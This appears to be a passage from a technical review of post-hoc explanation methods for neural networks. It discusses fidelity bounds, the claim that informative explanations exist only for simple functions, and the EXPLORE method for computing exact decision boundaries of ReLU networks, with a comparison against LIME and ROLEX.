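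In Nagarajan and Li's experiments with neural networks on standard regression datasets, ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 for neighbourhoods that were wide but still allowed a reasonable fit. At that rate, a hundred times more data would cut the complexity term to about a quarter. This is encouraging for small tabular problems, but they say their bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data. The theory then offers no assurance that the surrogates work on new cases, though they still may. The auditing result is more negative, because it proves that some audits must fail without enough data.

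Nagarajan and Li also measure fidelity differently. The usual measure tests the explanation of a real case on artificial points nearby. Their measure tests how well the explanation of a nearby, possibly artificial, point predicts the model's output for a real case. Because the test points are always realistic, the model's erratic behaviour on combinations of features that don't occur has less influence on the result.

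### What would make an explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the impossibility results by asking what a reader could learn from an explanation in principle. They start with all the models the reader considers possible, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then discard any that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if this last step removes enough models to lower the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

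By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Even an exact gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since a function can have a given slope at the input and take almost any value a short distance away. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

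A limit on the model's curvature fills this gap. Suppose the slope at x = 1 is −2 and the developer guarantees that the slope changes by no more than 4 per unit of x. Lowering x by 0.1 must then raise the output by 0.2, give or take 4 × 0.1²/2 = 0.02. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish such guarantees or certify that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. They doubt that, without either, current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

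Their definition is strict because it measures what an explanation adds for a reader who has ruled out almost no possible models, whereas trained models rarely behave as erratically as the worst member of their class. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that gradients and LIME beat guessing on some tabular networks, which they suspect were quite simple. The analysis also uses the exact gradient in place of LIME, although LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs over a neighbourhood.

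### Reading the boundary off the linear pieces

*EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) presents a method that computes a piecewise linear model's decision boundary instead of estimating it, given full access to the model. For g and an approval threshold of 1.1, the rising piece gives 2x = 1.1, so x = 0.55, and the falling piece gives 3 − 2x = 1.1, so x = 0.95. The lender therefore approves applicants between 0.55 and 0.95, and an applicant at 1 is 0.05 away from approval.

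EXPLORE does the same for a ReLU network with several features and classes:

1. Write the network as a formula, using its weights.
2. Divide the neighbourhood of the input into regions in which the network is linear. Each region is the set of points x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and the class scores there are Tx + c, for a matrix T and a vector c.
3. In each region, find the points at which two classes tie for the highest score. They form a flat piece of boundary, whose normal is the difference between the two classes' rows in T.
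4. Join these pieces to get the part of the neighbourhood that belongs to each class.

Heinrich and colleagues compared EXPLORE with LIME and with ROLEX, a 2023 method that places its samples around a boundary near the input. They did not test SHAP. The table shows the share of random nearby points that each explanation assigns to the same class as the network, averaged over inputs with at least two classes nearby.

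| Dataset | Features | Classes | LIME | ROLEX | EXPLORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal health | 5 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Prosper (loans) | 6 | 6 | 0.655 | 0.681 | 1.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6 | 8 | 0.277 | 0.624 | 1.000 |

EXPLORE scores perfectly by design because it uses the network's own formula, so anything below 1 would have meant a programming error. The findings are in the other two columns, which fit the pattern on two moons, where sampling near the boundary also improved a surrogate's fidelity. However, LIME's explanations were very stable in this test, changing less than ROLEX's when the input moved slightly.

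A single coefficient does not show every change that would alter the class. The network classifies the health of one fetus in the test data as "suspect", and the class would change if the baseline heart rate fell by 0.4 beats per minute or rose by 9.9. For another fetus, no change in heart rate alone changes the class within the neighbourhood searched, but the nearest boundary point differs by only 3.6 beats per minute, along with small changes in the other four features. Which boundary point is nearest depends on the features' units, as in SENECA's polynomial tests.

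Heinrich and colleagues call EXPLORE model-agnostic because its steps could apply to other kinds of model, such as random forests, but it needs the network's weights, so it isn't a black-box method. So far they have worked out the details only for simple feedforward networks. If a network uses smooth units instead of ReLUs, EXPLORE approximates them with straight pieces, so the boundary is no longer exact. With five or six features, an explanation takes a few seconds, about as long as with LIME. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of linear regions in the neighbourhood, so they advise keeping the neighbourhood small and preselecting the relevant features. The user gets a set of inequalities instead of a bar chart, and they leave the question of how well people understand these inequalities to future studies.
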